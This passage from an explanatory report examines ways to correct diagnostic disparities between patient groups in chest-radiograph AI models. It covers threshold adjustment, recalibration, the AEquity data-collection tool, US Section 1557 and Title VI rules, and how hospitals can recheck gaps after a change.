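Another option is to recalibrate the predicted risks within each group. For A and B this is the same as moving the thresholds. Once each group's predicted risks match its own frequency of disease, a shared cut-off of 10% risk falls at a score of 1.5 in A and 0.5 in B. The two remedies have different effects when the groups differ in prevalence. Recalibration would not change the predictions for E and F, whose predicted risks are already correct, so it is the safer choice for a hospital that isn't sure why its error rates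 differ. Like moving the thresholds, it needs enough patients in each group, and it can't improve how the model ranks patients within each group.

A developer can also give the model the patient's group as an input, so that it can learn to subtract the shift for patients in A. FairREAD, which Lotfinia and colleagues cite, combines image features with demographic details and then also applies thresholds for each subgroup. But a model that can recognise a group can also learn the mistakes in that group's records, as Jones and colleagues found with mislabelled radiographs.

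### Better data and retraining

*Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) sorts remedies by whether they act before, during or after training. Threshold adjustments act after training. When the model ranks one group's patients poorly, as it does for group C, only a remedy applied before or during training can help.

AEquity is a tool for deciding which data to collect. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, its developers started with 1,024 chest radiographs, half from Black patients and half from white patients. They trained a small network to compress and reconstruct each group's images, and used its learning curve to estimate how many examples a model would need. Depending on the estimate, they filled a training set of 30,000 with equal numbers from both groups or gave one group priority. The gap in AUC between Black and white patients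 shrank by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding.

| Finding | White patients' AUC, before and after | Black patients' AUC, before and after | Reported reduction in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 0.69, 0.70 | 0.64, 0.69 | 91% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.76, 0.76 | 0.75, 0.76 | 96.5% |
| Pneumonia | 0.67, 0.65 | 0.64, 0.64 | 60% |
| Consolidation (fluid-filled lung tissue) | 0.67, 0.63 | 0.65, 0.61 | 29% |

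Only the first row is a clear success. The 96.5% reduction nearly eliminated a gap that was already tiny. For pneumonia, the gap narrowed because the model got worse for white patients, and for consolidation the model got worse for both groups. Any report of a percentage reduction in a gap should include the results for each group.

The method did less for a larger and more accurate model, a vision transformer. The gap for a collapsed lung narrowed from 0.074 to 0.070, with slightly lower AUCs in both groups, and the gap for consolidation narrowed from 0.053 to 0.051. The clearest gain was for pneumonia, where the AUC for Black patients rose from 0.771 to 0.784 and the AUC for white patients did not fall.

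For Black patients on Medicaid, the study reports that the gap in miss rate shrank by 33.3% and the gap in sensitivity by 14.4%. The miss rate is one minus sensitivity, so the two gaps are the same size in percentage points. The reported percentages must therefore be relative to something else, which makes it hard to say how many more patients the model would catch.

The same study compares AEquity with recalibration on a different task, predicting deaths from survey data, and reports that AEquity closed more of the gap in AUC. Recalibration that preserves the ranking of patients within a group can't change that group's AUC, so AUC can't measure how well recalibration corrects a score shift.

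Collecting data is slow and expensive. The AEquity paper adds that targeted data collection from protected groups raises ethical concerns because of a long history of mistrust, and that when the labels are distorted, someone has to pay experts to make new ones.

More balanced data do not necessarily remove a score shift. When Lotfinia and colleagues trained encoders on different selections of the Boston data, the race gap in false alarms hardly changed.

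| What the encoder learned from | Race gap in false alarms per 100 healthy images |
|---|---|
| The hospital's usual mix of patients | 8.9 |
| Equal numbers from each race category | 9.6 |
| Reports with race, sex and age removed | 9.2 |
| Reports with race, sex and age added | 10.2 |
| Nothing (random settings) | 9.3 |
| Other data (nine public encoders) | 9.2 |

Balancing the pretraining data by race did not narrow the gap. The balanced set was small, with about 28,000 images compared with 180,000 in the usual mix, but even the untrained encoder did about as well. The experiment changed only the encoder. The researchers still fitted the final classifier to unbalanced data and used one threshold for all groups, and the shift may well arise at that stage. The result is therefore evidence against rebalanced pretraining as a remedy, but not against retraining the whole model.

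Lotfinia and colleagues advise developers and hospitals to examine each group's threshold before retraining. That is sensible, since checking a threshold takes almost no effort. But they did not test a threshold correction, and they leave open whether one could remove the gaps without harming any group.

### Corrections that fail at a new hospital

A correction fitted at one hospital can do harm at another. Suppose a second hospital buys the model with thresholds of 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, but its scanners produce no shift. Sensitivity would be 0.691 in A and 0.933 in B, and the false positive rates would be 0.067 and 0.309. The correction would recreate the original gap with the groups swapped, with A now under-diagnosed and B over-diagnosed.

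Real gaps vary in both size and direction between data sources. The typical gap in false alarms between racial groups was twice as large in Boston as at Stanford. In the 2021 audit, misses were more common among female patients in two collections and among male patients in the third.

Retrained models have the same problem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested models for chest, skin and eye images. According to Lotfinia and colleagues' summary, models corrected to be fair on data like their training data were not consistently fair on new test sets. A maker's claim to have removed a gap therefore applies only to the maker's own test data. A hospital can at least reset thresholds itself, if the maker allows it. The Medicaid study makes a similar case for group thresholds, which staff can see, log and recalibrate routinely, but it warns that they can't repair biased data.

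### What US law requires and permits

The most relevant American rule dates from May 2024 and implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It bars health care providers that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability "through the use of patient care decision support tools" (AGORA, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*). The rule covers anyone who takes Medicare payments, according to DLA Piper (2024).

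Providers must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure one of these traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. These duties are poorly suited to opposite errors. A radiograph model whose only input is the image does not use race, so only the general ban applies, however large the model's score shift. If the hospital then adds a separate threshold for each race, the tool uses race and the extra duties apply. DLA Piper makes a related criticism, that the rule does not directly address implicit bias.

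National Law Review reports that the rule doesn't prescribe specific corrections for hospitals to use. When the health department, HHS, judges whether a provider's efforts were reasonable, it may consider whether the provider has a process for evaluating its tools, such as questioning the developer or analysing complaints.

These provisions were still in force in 2026. A federal court struck down parts of the rule in October 2025, but HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) shows that the ruling concerned gender identity and did not affect the section on decision support tools. In June 2026, HHS said it would keep enforcing the rule's protections on race, age, disability and the remaining aspects of sex discrimination.

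A second change matters more for race-based thresholds. On July 23, 2026, HHS announced that it was ending disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. The Department of Justice (2025) had already changed its own Title VI rules. HHS will still treat statistical gaps as possible evidence of intentional discrimination, but its civil rights director said it would not press hospitals "to sort people by race to satisfy a statistic".

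LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers, reports that the department's deletions include a provision that had allowed recipients of federal money to give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately. A hospital might have used it to defend a lower threshold for an under-diagnosed race group. The change applies only to Title VI, so the Section 1557 rule stands. But Section 1557 builds on the older civil rights laws, and the department could come to interpret it the same way.

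Race-specific thresholds therefore carry more legal risk in late 2026 than they did in 2024, while hospitals face less pressure to remove unintended race gaps. Thresholds set by age or sex fall outside Title VI, but Section 1557 still covers them. Thresholds set by scanner or radiograph view don't classify patients by any protected trait, which is another reason to look for technical causes like these first.

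### Rechecking the gap after a change

The hospital should keep every patient's raw score so that it can calculate the result under both the old and the new thresholds. Most patients get the same result under both, so the comparison is informative only for patients whose result changes.

| Patients whose answer changed | Sick | Healthy | Share sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, scores from 1.0 to 1.5 (no longer flagged) | 92 | 1,349 | 6% |
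| B, scores from 0.5 to 1.0 (newly flagged) | 150 | 827 | 15% |

The newly flagged patients in B get further tests anyway, so the hospital learns which of them are sick without extra effort. The patients in A who are no longer flagged would normally go home, and nobody would learn which of them were sick, so the hospital should follow up a sample of them. In a sample of 200, it can expect to find about 13 with the disease. If it finds 30 or 40, it has raised A's threshold too far.

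The quickest warning is the share of patients flagged, which requires no diagnoses at all. Under the shared threshold, the model flagged 37% of A and 13% of B, and after the correction it should flag about 23% of each. (With unequal prevalence the expected shares would differ, so the hospital should work them out beforehand.)

Error rates take longer to measure. A hospital that tests 100 patients a week from each group could check the false-alarm rate after two weeks but would need twelve weeks to check the miss rate. Until then, it knows much more about how many false alarms the change adds in group B than about how many misses it prevents.

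The recheck needs new patients, because thresholds look good on the data used to set them. It also has to count patients, not images, or the hospital might keep adjusting thresholds in response to gaps that arose by chance.

To show that the gap has closed, the hospital should choose a margin in advance and require the whole confidence interval for the gap to fall within it. If the true sensitivity is 0.84 in both groups, this takes about 230 sick patients per group for a margin of 10 percentage points and about 915 for a margin of 5. Many hospitals will never see that many sick patients from their smaller groups and would have to pool results with other hospitals that use the same model and equipment.

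The recheck should include groups the correction did not target. Raising A's threshold could push missed diagnoses among young women in A above the clinic's limit, even if A's overall sensitivity meets its target.

McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* notes that the Section 1557 rule imposes a continuing duty to make reasonable efforts but sets no interval for reassessing a tool. A fixed yearly review would be too slow by itself, because a new scanner or a software update can shift scores overnight. In the first week after any such change, the hospital should compare the share of patients flagged in each group with the share before it, and repeat the full check if either has moved.
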